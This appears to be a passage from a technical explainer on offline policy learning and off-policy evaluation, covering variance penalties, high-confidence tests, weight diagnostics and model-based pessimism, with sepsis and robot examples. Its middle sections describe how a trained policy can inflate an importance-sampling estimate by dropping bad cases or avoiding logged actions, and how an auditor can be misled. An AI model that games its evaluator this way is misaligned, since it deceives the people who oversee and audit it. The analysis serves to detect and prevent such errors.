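A better estimator can also reduce the loss in success rate. Suppose the developer uses a doubly robust estimate with a perfect model, which predicts success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. The weights then multiply only the random variation around these predictions. At q = 1 the variance is 0.1 × 10² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 2.4, compared with 5.64 before. About 960 logs are now enough to make q = 1 the best choice, so a developer with 1,000 logs loses nothing, compared with 0.075 before. Real models are imperfect and would help less, but it still makes sense to look for a better estimator before restricting the agent.

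### A bound based on the difference between policies

Metelli and colleagues developed a similar penalty for agents that take many steps. Their method, Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling, runs the current policy to collect a batch of episodes, uses that batch to improve the policy several times, and then collects a new batch. Reusing episodes saves data, but the method must detect when the policy has changed too much to be evaluated from the old batch.

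They prove that, for a given policy and any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

V(π) ≥ V̂(π) − M · √((1 − δ)·d₂/(δN))

As before, M is the largest possible absolute return, and d₂ measures how much the two policies' episodes differ. The method maximises the right-hand side. Unlike the sample variance, d₂ does not depend on which returns are in the logs. But for a long episode, its exact value depends on how the environment works, so the method estimates it by calculating the difference between the policies at each logged situation, multiplying these differences over the episode, and averaging the products over episodes.

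This bound is safe, but it requires many logs because it allows for the worst possible pattern of returns. In the two-action example with δ = 0.05, the best q is only 0.38 with 10,000 logs and reaches 1 at about 19,000. With a penalty of two standard errors, it reaches 1 at about 2,500.

Metelli and colleagues tried different values of δ on a task that involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 0.4 worked best. At 0.2, the penalty kept the policy so close to the previous one that it never reached the best performance. Near 1, the penalty was too weak and performance was also worse. At exactly 1, the penalty vanishes because 1 − δ is zero, and the supposed lower bound rose to values that no policy could achieve. The same failure occurs when searching for the highest raw estimate.

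The settings that worked best for learning gave very weak guarantees. A δ of 0.4 means the bound holds with at least 60% probability. When the policies were neural networks, the best δ of those tried for the main version of the method was 0.99 on all four tasks, which guarantees only a 1% probability. The theorem also assumes that the policy was chosen without looking at the batch, but the method picks the policy whose bound is highest on that batch. The final bound is therefore useful for guiding the search but doesn't guarantee the chosen policy's performance.

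It was competitive as a learning method. With neural networks, it scored 4,843 on the pole-balancing task and 88.7 on a swimming task. Trust Region Policy Optimization, an established method that limits how far each update moves the policy, scored 4,870 and 96.0.

Islam, Sinha and colleagues later penalised the variance of rewards weighted by the situation weights described earlier, instead of by whole-episode weights (*Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization*, 2022). They found this most useful when the data came from random behaviour or differed greatly from what the policy would encounter.

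### An effective-sample-size penalty in intensive care

Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *POPCORN*, applied a variance penalty to the records of 10,142 intensive-care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, the policy chose among 20 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, making up to 71 decisions per stay. They used a self-normalised, per-decision estimate that had worked well in simulations, but on the hospital records its variance was too high for it to be useful.

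Their objective was to maximise

L(θ) + λ · [V̂(π) − λ_ESS/√ESS(π)]

θ stands for the parameters of a learned model of patients, and L measures how well the model predicts their recorded measurements. A planning algorithm uses the model to find the policy π. ESS is the effective sample size, estimated from the weights at each hour and summed across hours. With λ_ESS set to 4, a fall in effective sample size from 100 to 25 would raise the penalty from 0.4 to 0.8.

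The penalty follows from the work of Metelli and colleagues, since d₂/N is one divided by the effective sample size. They had already replaced d₂/N with an estimate based on the weights, because the original penalty was often too cautious in practice.

Futoma and colleagues also prohibited any treatment that they estimated doctors would give similar patients less than 3% of the time. This limits the ratio for any one decision to about 33, although the ratios still multiply from hour to hour. They saw the rule as a safety measure too, because it stops the policy from recommending rare or untried treatments. They trained randomised policies, which are generally easier to evaluate from logs.

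Their method did better than two simpler approaches. One first trained a model only to predict the measurements and then found a policy for it, which had a much lower estimated value. The other trained only for estimated value, and its model made absurd forecasts of blood pressure. The combined method's policy was also the closest of the three to the doctors' treatment. The team suggested that it might be as good as the doctors' decisions or slightly better. But nobody treated patients with it, so nobody has directly measured how much the restrictions reduced the policy's performance.

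A ban can sacrifice much more reward than a penalty when data are plentiful. Suppose the service in the two-action example had chosen B only 2% of the time. A variance penalty would at first discourage B, but with enough logs the policy would still switch to it. A ban with a 3% threshold would rule B out however many logs there were, giving up the full 0.1. That loss may be acceptable if rare treatments might be dangerous in ways the reward doesn't capture. If the only purpose is to reduce variance, the threshold should fall as data accumulate.

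### Testing the policy on separate logs

A penalty makes a bad choice of policy less likely, but in practice the user rarely learns how likely a bad choice is. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set a minimum acceptable value and a permitted error probability δ. The method uses some of the logs to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower bound on its value. It returns the policy only if the bound meets the minimum, so the probability of returning a policy whose value is below the minimum is at most δ.

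The separate test matters because chance successes in the first set of logs don't help the policy pass on the second. But repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives the probability of at least one error in k rounds as at most kδ. With δ = 0.05, this bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything.

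Suppose the service wants 95% confidence that always choosing B would be better than its existing policy, which has a value of 0.51. The improvement is 0.09, but the estimate from a single log has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Under a normal approximation, the service would need about 1,800 test logs for an even chance of reaching that confidence and about 5,600 for a 90% chance.

Proposing a more cautious policy wouldn't help. Choosing B 20% of the time would improve the value by only 0.01, and the standard error of the estimated improvement would also be one-ninth as large, so the chance of passing would be the same. In this example, a test of improvement therefore gives the developer no reason to switch only partly to B. The earlier penalty favoured a mixture because it applied to the uncertainty of the policy's whole value, including the part shared with the existing policy.

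### What recent methods use

Researchers still subtract a measure of uncertainty, but they now calculate it differently. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives the general form as estimated value minus a penalty, which can reflect uncertainty in a learned model of rewards or in an importance-sampling estimate. The thesis develops versions that are practical to optimise on large datasets.

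*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes recent theoretical work showing that when the logging policy is known, efficient learning doesn't require logs that cover every action well. Roughly, the logs need to cover what a good policy would do, because the penalty keeps the search away from poorly covered alternatives.

Other methods alternate between learning and collecting data. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) studies a setting where developers repeatedly deploy a policy, log its decisions, and train the next policy on all the logs so far. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses capped weights and a variance penalty in each round, so the policy changes more slowly where coverage is poor than where the data support a change.

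Collecting new logs after each policy update can greatly reduce the reward lost to the penalty. In the two-action example, a developer with 1,000 logs would train a policy that chooses B about 25% of the time. The next 1,000 logs would then contain about 250 cases of B instead of 100. If the developer pools both batches and treats them as coming from a policy that chose B about 17% of the time, the best q rises to 1, compared with 0.44 if all 2,000 logs came from the original policy. A small step towards B provides evidence for a larger one, but only if the service can log new decisions.

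Separate testing has also spread. *SNPL* (2025) extends high-confidence policy improvement to several outcomes and returns to the existing policy if any outcome's lower bound is too low. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same kind of test for policies that can decline to choose an action. It replaces each abstention with the existing policy's choice before testing for improvement.

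Some of this work concerns language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on its unsafe behaviour. If the bound is too high, the method returns no model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies systems that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its safe method chooses an N above 1 only if the lower bound on the improvement is positive. As data accumulate, the method converges on the best N among those it considers.

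### Learning well and being easy to evaluate

Most of these methods use the penalty to get a higher return. The right penalty is then whichever one leads to the best policy, and the developer can drop it if they find that policy some other way. A penalty meant to help someone else evaluate the agent has a different purpose, and it may lower the return even if the developer already knows which policy is best.

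Suppose the developer has tested B thoroughly and knows that it succeeds 60% of the time, but an auditor has only 1,000 of the old logs. Learning requires no penalty, and the agent should always choose B. The auditor's estimate for that policy would have a standard error of 0.075. If the agent chose B only 25% of the time, the standard error would fall to 0.020, but there would be about 7,500 more failures per 100,000 users. The auditor could get the same accuracy by observing about 600 new runs of the policy that always chooses B. Restricting the agent would make sense only if those runs were impossible or very harmful.

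Some errors that help a learner would mislead an auditor. If the developer caps the weights at 5, the variance for a policy that always chooses B falls from 5.64 to 1.41, but the average estimate also falls, from 0.6 to 0.3. A developer might welcome the low estimate as a reason not to rely on an action with little data, but an auditor would wrongly conclude that the policy fails most of the time. A penalty meant to help the auditor therefore has to include bias as well as variance.

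The auditor also needs a number that doesn't depend on the developer's search. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) discusses Seldonian algorithms, which grew out of high-confidence policy improvement and return a solution only if it passes a statistical test. Such an algorithm can certify its own solution, but it can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. An auditor could instead calculate a lower bound on the finished policy's value without running it, using a method such as the one in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The auditor would need logs that the developer hadn't used for training and that contain enough of the actions the policy takes.

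## How a policy can exploit the estimate

A variance penalty discourages policies whose estimates depend on a few heavily weighted successes. But a policy can also get a high estimate by giving no weight to the cases that went badly, even though the logs contain no evidence about how it would handle those cases.

### Dropping the bad cases

Suppose doctors tossed a coin to choose treatment A or B for each of the four patients in a log. Three patients survived, for a return of 1 each, and one died, for a return of −1. Suppose also that the treatment made no difference to any of them, so every policy would have earned an average return of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 on these patients.

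Suppose a policy gives the three survivors the treatment they received in the log and gives the fourth patient the other one. Each survivor has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the patient who died has a weight of zero. The plain importance-sampling estimate is (2 + 2 + 2 + 0)/4 = 1.5, which is more than any policy could achieve. The self-normalised estimate divides by the sum of the weights, 6, and comes to 1, which would mean that every patient survives. The fourth patient's outcome has no effect on either estimate, but a hospital that adopted the policy would still have to treat patients like that one.

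Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, called this problem *propensity overfitting*. In ordinary overfitting, a model fits chance patterns in the outcomes. Here the policy fits the record of which actions the logging policy happened to take. This requires no intent, and the policy need not contain any information about the evaluator. The training algorithm changes the policy in whatever direction raises the estimate, and removing a death from the average raises it just as preventing the death would. (Whether an agent might behave differently because it is being tested is a separate question.)

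*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) gives an example of how large the error can be. In half of all situations, one action earns 1 and the others earn 0. In the other half, half of the actions earn −1 and the rest earn −5. The best policy earns 1 in the first half and −1 in the second, so its value is 0. The logging policy chooses actions uniformly at random. Because the log has fewer entries than there are actions, the example assumes that only one entry has a reward of 1.

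The policy with the highest estimate repeats the one action that earned 1 and, in every other logged situation, picks an action that the log doesn't contain there. Only one case keeps any weight, so the self-normalised estimate is 1. With 100 actions and 50 logs, the plain estimate would be 100 × 1/50 = 2. But in an unfavourable situation where the logged action earned −1, the best possible reward there, the policy picks an unlogged action that is about as likely to earn −5 as −1. If there are many situations and the policy picks among unlogged actions at random, its true value is about −1.5.

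This is even easier in long episodes, because the logged data can contain only a small share of the possible sequences of actions. Liu and colleagues describe a choice between two options. The first earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its value is 0. The second, which resembles a risky operation, has a 50% chance of earning 1 at once and otherwise leads to a long series of decisions that always ends at −5, so its value is −2. With 20 decisions in the series and two actions each time, there are over a million possible sequences, and 1,000 logged episodes will miss nearly all of them. A policy can therefore choose the second option and then follow a sequence that isn't in the data. Every logged episode that ended at −5 then gets a weight of zero, and the self-normalised estimate is 1.

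### When every weight is zero

As in the earlier 50-step example, a policy that matches none of the logged cases has a plain estimate of zero and a sample variance of zero. When returns are negative, as they would be if a hospital counted only deaths and complications, any policy that overlaps with the log has a negative estimate, and a variance penalty lowers its score further. A policy with no overlap scores zero, the highest score available. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the logs, but here it favours a policy that the logs can't evaluate.

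Swaminathan and Joachims saw this happen in training. They reused the four labelled datasets from their tests of the variance penalty and shifted all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is best. The table shows the results for two datasets. The average weight should be close to 1.

| Training method | Rewards | TMC: average weight | TMC: wrong labels | LYRL: average weight | LYRL: wrong labels |
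|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | Negative | 0.000 | 17.31 | 0.175 | 2.40 |
| Variance penalty | Positive | 2.802 | 2.15 | 1.230 | 0.91 |
| Self-normalised, with variance penalty | Negative | 0.941 | 2.08 | 0.945 | 0.80 |
| Self-normalised, with variance penalty | Positive | 0.938 | 2.07 | 0.945 | 0.80 |

With negative rewards on TMC, the trained policy put almost no probability on the logged choices. It got 17 of 22 labels wrong, while the logging policy got about 3 wrong and tossing a coin for each label would get about 11 wrong.

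When rewards were positive, the policy made the opposite error and repeated logged actions too often, because each repetition adds to the plain estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs and 1,000 possible outputs, and the right output earns 2 while any other earns 1. If no input appears twice in the log, a policy that copies every logged output gives each case a weight of 1,000. Its estimate is then at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2. Self-normalising largely removed the effect of the shift and reduced errors on all four datasets.

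### The policy of never treating

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar distortion in hospital records for a policy that nobody had trained. The data covered 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy had to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The paper compared a learned policy with the doctors' decisions, random choices and never giving either treatment. Never treating appeared best on a self-normalised, per-decision estimate.

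Only patients who received neither treatment kept any weight, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated because they are less ill. In principle, the weights correct for this, because a very sick patient whom the doctors left untreated would get a large weight and so represent all the similar patients they did treat. But if the log contains no such patient, the estimate leaves these cases out.

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) reports the same pattern. In its comparison, a policy of giving no drugs looked better than both the doctors and the AI Clinician, a well-known learned policy for sepsis. A learned value function can give a more sensible estimate. The one trained in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) predicted a higher risk of death without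 treatment for patients who later died.

Training can push a policy in the same direction. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. The records contained many such patients who had died despite aggressive treatment and almost none who had gone untreated, so the untested option looked better. The policy in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) also differed from the doctors' decisions for patients with the most severe organ failure. The team thought a lack of data was the likely reason and suggested not relying on the policy for those patients.

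*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a reply to critics by the AI Clinician's developers, denies that their policy had this problem. It argues that importance sampling uses the stretches of treatment where the policy and the doctors agree, and that nothing indicates that the policy favours the least sick patients. The first point is correct, but the estimate will still be too high if agreement is more common among patients who would have recovered anyway.

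A better test is to compare the patients who have nonzero weight with all the others. Gottesman and colleagues did this for their own learned policy. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had nonzero weight. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had nonzero weight, and their average stay was 6 periods.

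### Why the usual safeguards can miss it

Suppose that 80% of patients are mildly ill and that 95% of them survive whatever the treatment. The other 20% are severely ill, and doctors treat 99.9% of them. Severely ill patients have a 50% chance of surviving if treated and a 10% chance if not. A learned policy that copies the doctors for mild cases but never treats severe ones would reduce overall survival from 86% to 78%.

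A log of 1,000 patients contains 0.2 untreated severe cases on average, and about 82% of such logs contain none. In those logs, the self-normalised estimate is just the survival rate of the mild cases, about 95%, with a standard error of less than one percentage point, so a variance penalty would hardly affect this policy.

Testing the policy on another 1,000 patients treated by the same doctors probably wouldn't help. The second log would probably contain no untreated severe cases either, so the estimate would again be about 95%. Held-out logs can reveal patterns that appear in one log by chance, but here the same cases are missing from both. Liu and colleagues make this point about using importance sampling to select a policy and then to evaluate it.

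Shifting the rewards helps only with some estimators. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the missing patients count as deaths, so the plain estimate is about 76%, slightly below the true value. This form of avoidance therefore can't inflate a lower bound based on plain estimates with known propensities and non-negative returns, like those in the high-confidence tests described earlier. But plain estimates vary so much that analysts often prefer self-normalised ones. A shift doesn't help there, because adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to every policy's self-normalised estimate and leaves the ranking unchanged.

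Self-normalisation, which *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes as a standard tool, stops a policy from gaining by making all the weights larger or smaller, but the policy can still move weight from one kind of patient to another. In this example, severe cases make up 20% of arrivals but have none of the weight. Liu and colleagues point out that a policy can change how patients are treated but not who arrives, so the weights should average about 1 for each kind of starting situation.

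One could also ban actions that the logging policy rarely takes, as the hospital study did with a 3% threshold. That would work here, because doctors leave only 0.1% of severe cases untreated. But suppose they leave 5% of some group untreated, and the log contains ten patients from that group. There is a 60% chance that all ten received treatment. If they all did, the threshold would still allow the policy to withhold treatment from this group, although the log would contain no example of what happens to these patients without it.

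### Allowing only actions logged in similar situations

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose allowing an action only if the log contains it in the same or a nearby situation. Two patients count as nearby if the distance between their recorded measurements is within a chosen radius. The training procedure sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. It then maximises a self-normalised estimate with capped weights, minus a variance penalty. In the example above, the policy couldn't withhold treatment from a severe case unless the log contained a similar patient who had gone untreated.

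A group of similar cases provably can't lose all its weight if the policy changes gradually from one situation to the next. Such a group consists of all the logged cases within a radius ρ of a given logged situation.

1. Propensities are at most 1, so each case's weight at that step is at least as large as the policy's probability of the logged action.
2. In the central situation, every allowed action appears somewhere in the group, so the policy's probabilities for these actions add up to 1.
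3. If moving a distance d changes the probability of any action by at most L·d, each of these probabilities is at most ρ·L lower for the nearby cases.

With |A| possible actions, the weights in the group therefore sum to at least

1 − ρ·L·|A|

With 25 actions and ρ·L = 0.01, this is 0.75. It is a weak guarantee, because the weights of 20 similar cases should sum to about 20. It also applies to only one decision at a time, so a policy might still combine individually allowed actions into a sequence that no logged patient received.

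The restriction loosens as data accumulate. With enough logs, every action that the logging policy might take in a situation will have been logged in a similar one, so the policy being trained can use it. A fixed propensity threshold would still exclude actions that the logging policy takes too rarely, no matter how much data is collected.

#### The tumour simulator

Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of chemotherapy for low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. Each month for 30 months, the policy decides whether to give a dose. The reward is higher if the tumour shrinks and lower if the drug concentration is high. The logging policy followed a nine-month dosing schedule 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random. Scores are scaled so that random decisions get 0 and the best policy found by training in the simulator gets 100.

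They trained each policy on 1,000 episodes and estimated its value from 1,000 others. They then measured the true value by running the policy 1,000 times. The table shows averages over five repetitions, with standard errors.

| Method | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby actions only | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.9 |
| Variance penalty | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 ± 14.3 |
| Minimum propensity | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 ± 13.6 |
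| Nine-month schedule | 68.1 | – |

Using held-out episodes and self-normalising the estimates did not reliably prevent overestimation. The minimum-propensity rule could do little to prevent it, because every action had a propensity of 0.15 or 0.85. A threshold would either allow both actions or force the policy to follow the nine-month schedule.

An overestimate of 15.7 with a standard error of 14.3 is weak evidence on its own, but other versions of the experiment strengthen the case. When the team estimated the propensities with a neural network instead of using the true ones, the overestimate was 43.0 (standard error 12.9) for the variance-penalised policy and 0.9 for the nearby-actions method.

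The nearby-actions method wasn't always the best. In the main experiment, the recorded measurements left out part of the patient's condition, and two methods based on learned value functions scored below 20. In a version of the simulator with complete measurements, one of these methods scored 100 and the nearby-actions method scored 89.5. The variance-penalised policy scored 63.3 in that version, and its estimate was 30.8 too high, with a standard error of 12.6.

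#### The sepsis records

The same team trained policies on the records of 14,971 sepsis patients, with a return of 100 for survival and 0 for death. The doctors scored 81.1 on the 2,995 test patients. Nobody used the learned policies on patients, so the policies' true values are unknown. The team normally considered only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on a validation set, but also repeated the analysis without this minimum.

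| Method | Estimate with floor | Effective sample size | Estimate without floor | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby actions only | 92.3 | 437 | 87.6 | 528 |
| Minimum propensity | 90.2 | 298 | 82.4 | 21 |
| Variance penalty | 86.9 | 289 | 82.4 | 21 |
| Value function that penalises poorly covered actions | 27.0 | 218 | 96.3 | 1.3 |

Without the floor, the policy with the highest estimate had an effective sample size of about one patient and a bootstrap interval from 57 to 100. Adding the floor lowered the same method's estimate to 27.0. The nearby-actions method kept a large effective sample size even without the floor.

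Liu and colleagues also measured the share of the total weight in the training data that went to patients who had died. It was 2.8% for the nearby-actions method and 0.3% for the variance penalty. With returns of 0 and 100, this share is also the policy's estimated death rate. A good policy should give less weight to deaths that better treatment would prevent, but about 19% of the test patients died under the doctors' care, so 0.3% is not believable and 2.8% is probably too low. For the sickest patients, the nearby-actions policy mostly chose treatments similar to the doctors', while the variance-penalised policy often chose different ones.

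The radius affects how well the method works. As it grew from 0.4 to 1.0, the estimate on the training data rose from 91.6 to 99.1. On the test data, the estimate peaked at 91.5 with a radius of 0.8, and the effective sample size fell from 1,278 to 542 over the whole range. The method also needs a sensible measure of distance. If two patients have similar measurements but differ in something important that the distance barely reflects, an action logged for one may be dangerous for the other.

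### Two checks on the weights

Analysts can detect many of these errors by examining the weights, first checking whether they average about 1 before any self-normalisation. In the example with mild and severe cases, they average 0.8 because a fifth of the patients have dropped out. For the policy that chooses the risky operation, they average 0.5.

In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues applied this check to logs of over 103 million ad impressions. For a policy that picks products at random, the average weight was 0.982 for ads with one product and 0.931 for ads with two, although the logging policy could have produced every possible ad. Nobody had trained this random policy to exploit the logs, so a low average doesn't show that a policy has overfitted, but it suggests that important cases are missing. The researchers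 warn that self-normalised estimates can "fail catastrophically" when the variance is very high, because the average weight is then systematically too low.

The second check is a minimum effective sample size. If one case in a log of 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 0, the average weight is exactly 1, but the effective sample size is also 1. Each check can miss what the other catches. The policy that never treats severe cases has an effective sample size of 800 out of 1,000, so it would easily pass the second check. A policy can also give every logged action a thousandth of its original probability. All the weights are then equal, so the usual formula gives an effective sample size equal to the size of the log, but the average weight is 0.001.

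Some policies pass both checks. If the mild cases had weights of 1.25 and the severe cases had weights of 0, the average would be 1 and the effective sample size would still be 800. An analyst would notice the problem only by averaging the weights separately for mild and severe cases. Even this would probably not reveal a very rare disaster that is missing from the logs, like the one in the earlier example with an average weight of 0.99.

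Making the checks part of the training objective could weaken them. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) uses Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to explain why maximising an estimate tends to cause overfitting. The same could happen to checks such as the average weight or the effective sample size if they became targets. The paper also widens the confidence interval when the effective sample size is low, because the usual variance estimates are then too small. In simulations, this cut the data needed for reliable intervals by a factor of up to 60.

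A low effective sample size doesn't prove that a policy has exploited the estimate, because small differences from the doctors' decisions add up over a long stay. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that its policy was better than the doctors' by 0.214, on a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as 1. The policy's effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, but a simpler policy trained only to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of just 2.5. The estimate was doubly robust, so with so few effective patients it depended heavily on the learned value function.

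For a second hospital, Pei and colleagues set limits on the weights in advance. They mixed each policy with an estimate of the doctors' own policy until the effective sample size at every step was at least ten patients or 10% of the validation set, whichever was larger. No patient could have more than 10% of the total weight. These limits make the evaluation more reliable, but the estimate then describes the mixture, so the hospital couldn't rely on it if it used the original policy.

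## Staying where the model is accurate, and how far this narrows behaviour

Penalties based on importance sampling keep a policy close to the logging policy. But a learned model of the environment also predicts the results of unlogged actions, sometimes accurately. Developers who train a policy inside such a model can therefore penalise the policy for taking actions where the model is unreliable, whether or not the logging policy took those actions.

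### Subtracting the model's uncertainty from the reward

A policy trained inside a model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot runs faster when it leans further forward, training will favour leaning, and no new data will correct the error. To prevent this, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r(s,a) with

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · u(s,a)

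where u(s,a) is an upper limit on the model's error about what follows action a in situation s. Write U(π) for the total discounted u that policy π collects over an episode in the model. If λ is large enough, the model's estimate of the policy's value is wrong by at most λ·U(π). The penalty therefore limits the estimation error directly, and it leads to a guarantee about performance:

1. The trained policy's true value is at least its penalised value in the model, because the penalty is at least as large as the error.
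2. Training maximised the penalised value, so no other policy π has a higher one.
3. The penalised value of π is its predicted value minus λ·U(π), and its predicted value is at least its true value minus λ·U(π).

Together, these steps give

V(trained policy) ≥ V(π) − 2λ·U(π) for every policy π.

Suppose the best policy has a value of 100 and a penalty of 30, while the logging policy has a value of 70 and a penalty of 2. Comparing the trained policy with the best policy guarantees it a value of only 100 − 2 × 30 = 40, but comparing it with the logging policy guarantees 70 − 2 × 2 = 66. The trained policy may do much better than 66, but only if the model is accurate about actions that the logging policy didn't take.

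The theory requires a very severe penalty. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, λ is 99 when u measures the largest error in the predicted probability of any event. An error of one percentage point then subtracts 0.99 from a step's reward, which can be at most 1. Nobody can calculate this u without knowing the real environment, so Yu and colleagues trained several models, each predicting an average and a spread for the next situation, and used the largest spread as u. On the standard benchmarks they used values of λ from 0.5 to 5, mostly chosen by trying several and keeping the one that performed best. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their results, and a hospital with only old records couldn't choose λ this way.

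The predicted spread is also large wherever outcomes are random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual penalty as disagreement among the models, which reflects uncertainty due to limited data. A penalty on spread discourages prescribing a drug with variable effects even after thousands of patients have taken it, while a penalty on disagreement shrinks as records accumulate.

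### Treating unfamiliar situations as failure

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They trained four models and classed an action as unknown if the models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the simulation, an unknown action sends the agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a negative reward at every step. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations, whereas HALT prevents it from returning.

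Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this pessimistic model can't be much higher than its true value if the model is accurate in the regions classed as known. But it can be far lower if the policy soon enters unknown regions, so the method may rate a good but unfamiliar policy as terrible. For the policies the method trained on four simulated robots, the pessimistic value tracked the true value closely and never substantially exceeded it. Such a value would help someone judge the policy without running it.

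Later papers build on both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the gradual penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated episode when it reaches states unlike those in the logged data, and sets the reward to zero from then on. This deters the agent only if continuing would have earned more than zero. If every reward is zero or negative, ending the episode becomes attractive, just as avoiding the logged actions did under a variance penalty.

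### Results with and without the penalty

Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots, with and without the penalty. In two tasks, the robots had to walk or run forwards, as in the logs. In the other two, the logs came from robots learning to run forwards, but the new policy had to make a two-legged robot jump while running or a four-legged one run at a 30-degree angle. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over six training runs.

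| Task | With penalty | Without penalty | Best logged episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running forwards | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,409 ± 429 | – |
| Walking forwards | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,421 ± 359 | – |
| Jumping | 4,017 ± 144 | −981 ± 5,625 | 1,809 |
| Running at 30 degrees | 2,531 ± 137 | 19 ± 49 | 2,312 |

The penalty made no difference to the average return for running forwards, but it was essential for running at an angle. The evidence from jumping is less clear, because results without the penalty varied greatly and a closely related method that also had no penalty averaged 2,971.

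In one case from the same paper, the penalty seems to have done harm. Half of the logs for a hopping robot came from an expert policy. Imitating the logs scored 112, where 100 is expert performance. The penalised method scored 24, and its unpenalised predecessor scored 56. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that the method often fails to match an expert even when the logs contain expert behaviour. Poor uncertainty estimates may be partly responsible. According to *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), they often make penalised policies perform worse and generalise poorly.

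A better learning method may not need the penalty. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models and a policy with memory, which was trained to do well on average across the models. They cut simulated episodes short when the models' predictions differed more than they ever do on the logged data, but didn't count this as failure. They then added penalties of different strengths. Scores run roughly from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert.

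| Tasks | No penalty | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Handling objects | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues chose the other settings for that version. The averages also hide large gains on individual tasks. On one set of logs from a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. But the tasks that gained needed penalties of different strengths, and the team found the best strength by testing policies in the real environment.

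Yu and colleagues needed a penalty to stop their policy from exploiting the model, so in some tasks the penalty improved both the return and the accuracy of the estimate. If a developer can prevent exploitation another way, the penalty is more likely to reduce the return.

### Predictable but unlike the logs

The jumping policy earned more than twice as much reward as the best logged episode, so it must have behaved very differently from the logged robots. But the model had learned from their running how leg movements affect the body, which was enough to train a good jump. A policy can therefore be predictable without being close to the logging policy.

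The difference matters because each estimator needs a different property. Suppose doctors have always given 5 or 15 milligrams of a drug whose effect increases smoothly with the dose. Importance sampling can't evaluate a policy of giving 10 milligrams, but a model could predict its effect quite well. A policy that copies the doctors is easy to evaluate by averaging the logged outcomes, even if individual patients respond unpredictably. An auditor who relies on importance sampling may therefore gain nothing from a policy trained to be predictable.

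Keeping close to the logs also narrows behaviour more than necessary when the model generalises well. It rules out the 10-milligram dose, while a good uncertainty penalty would allow it.

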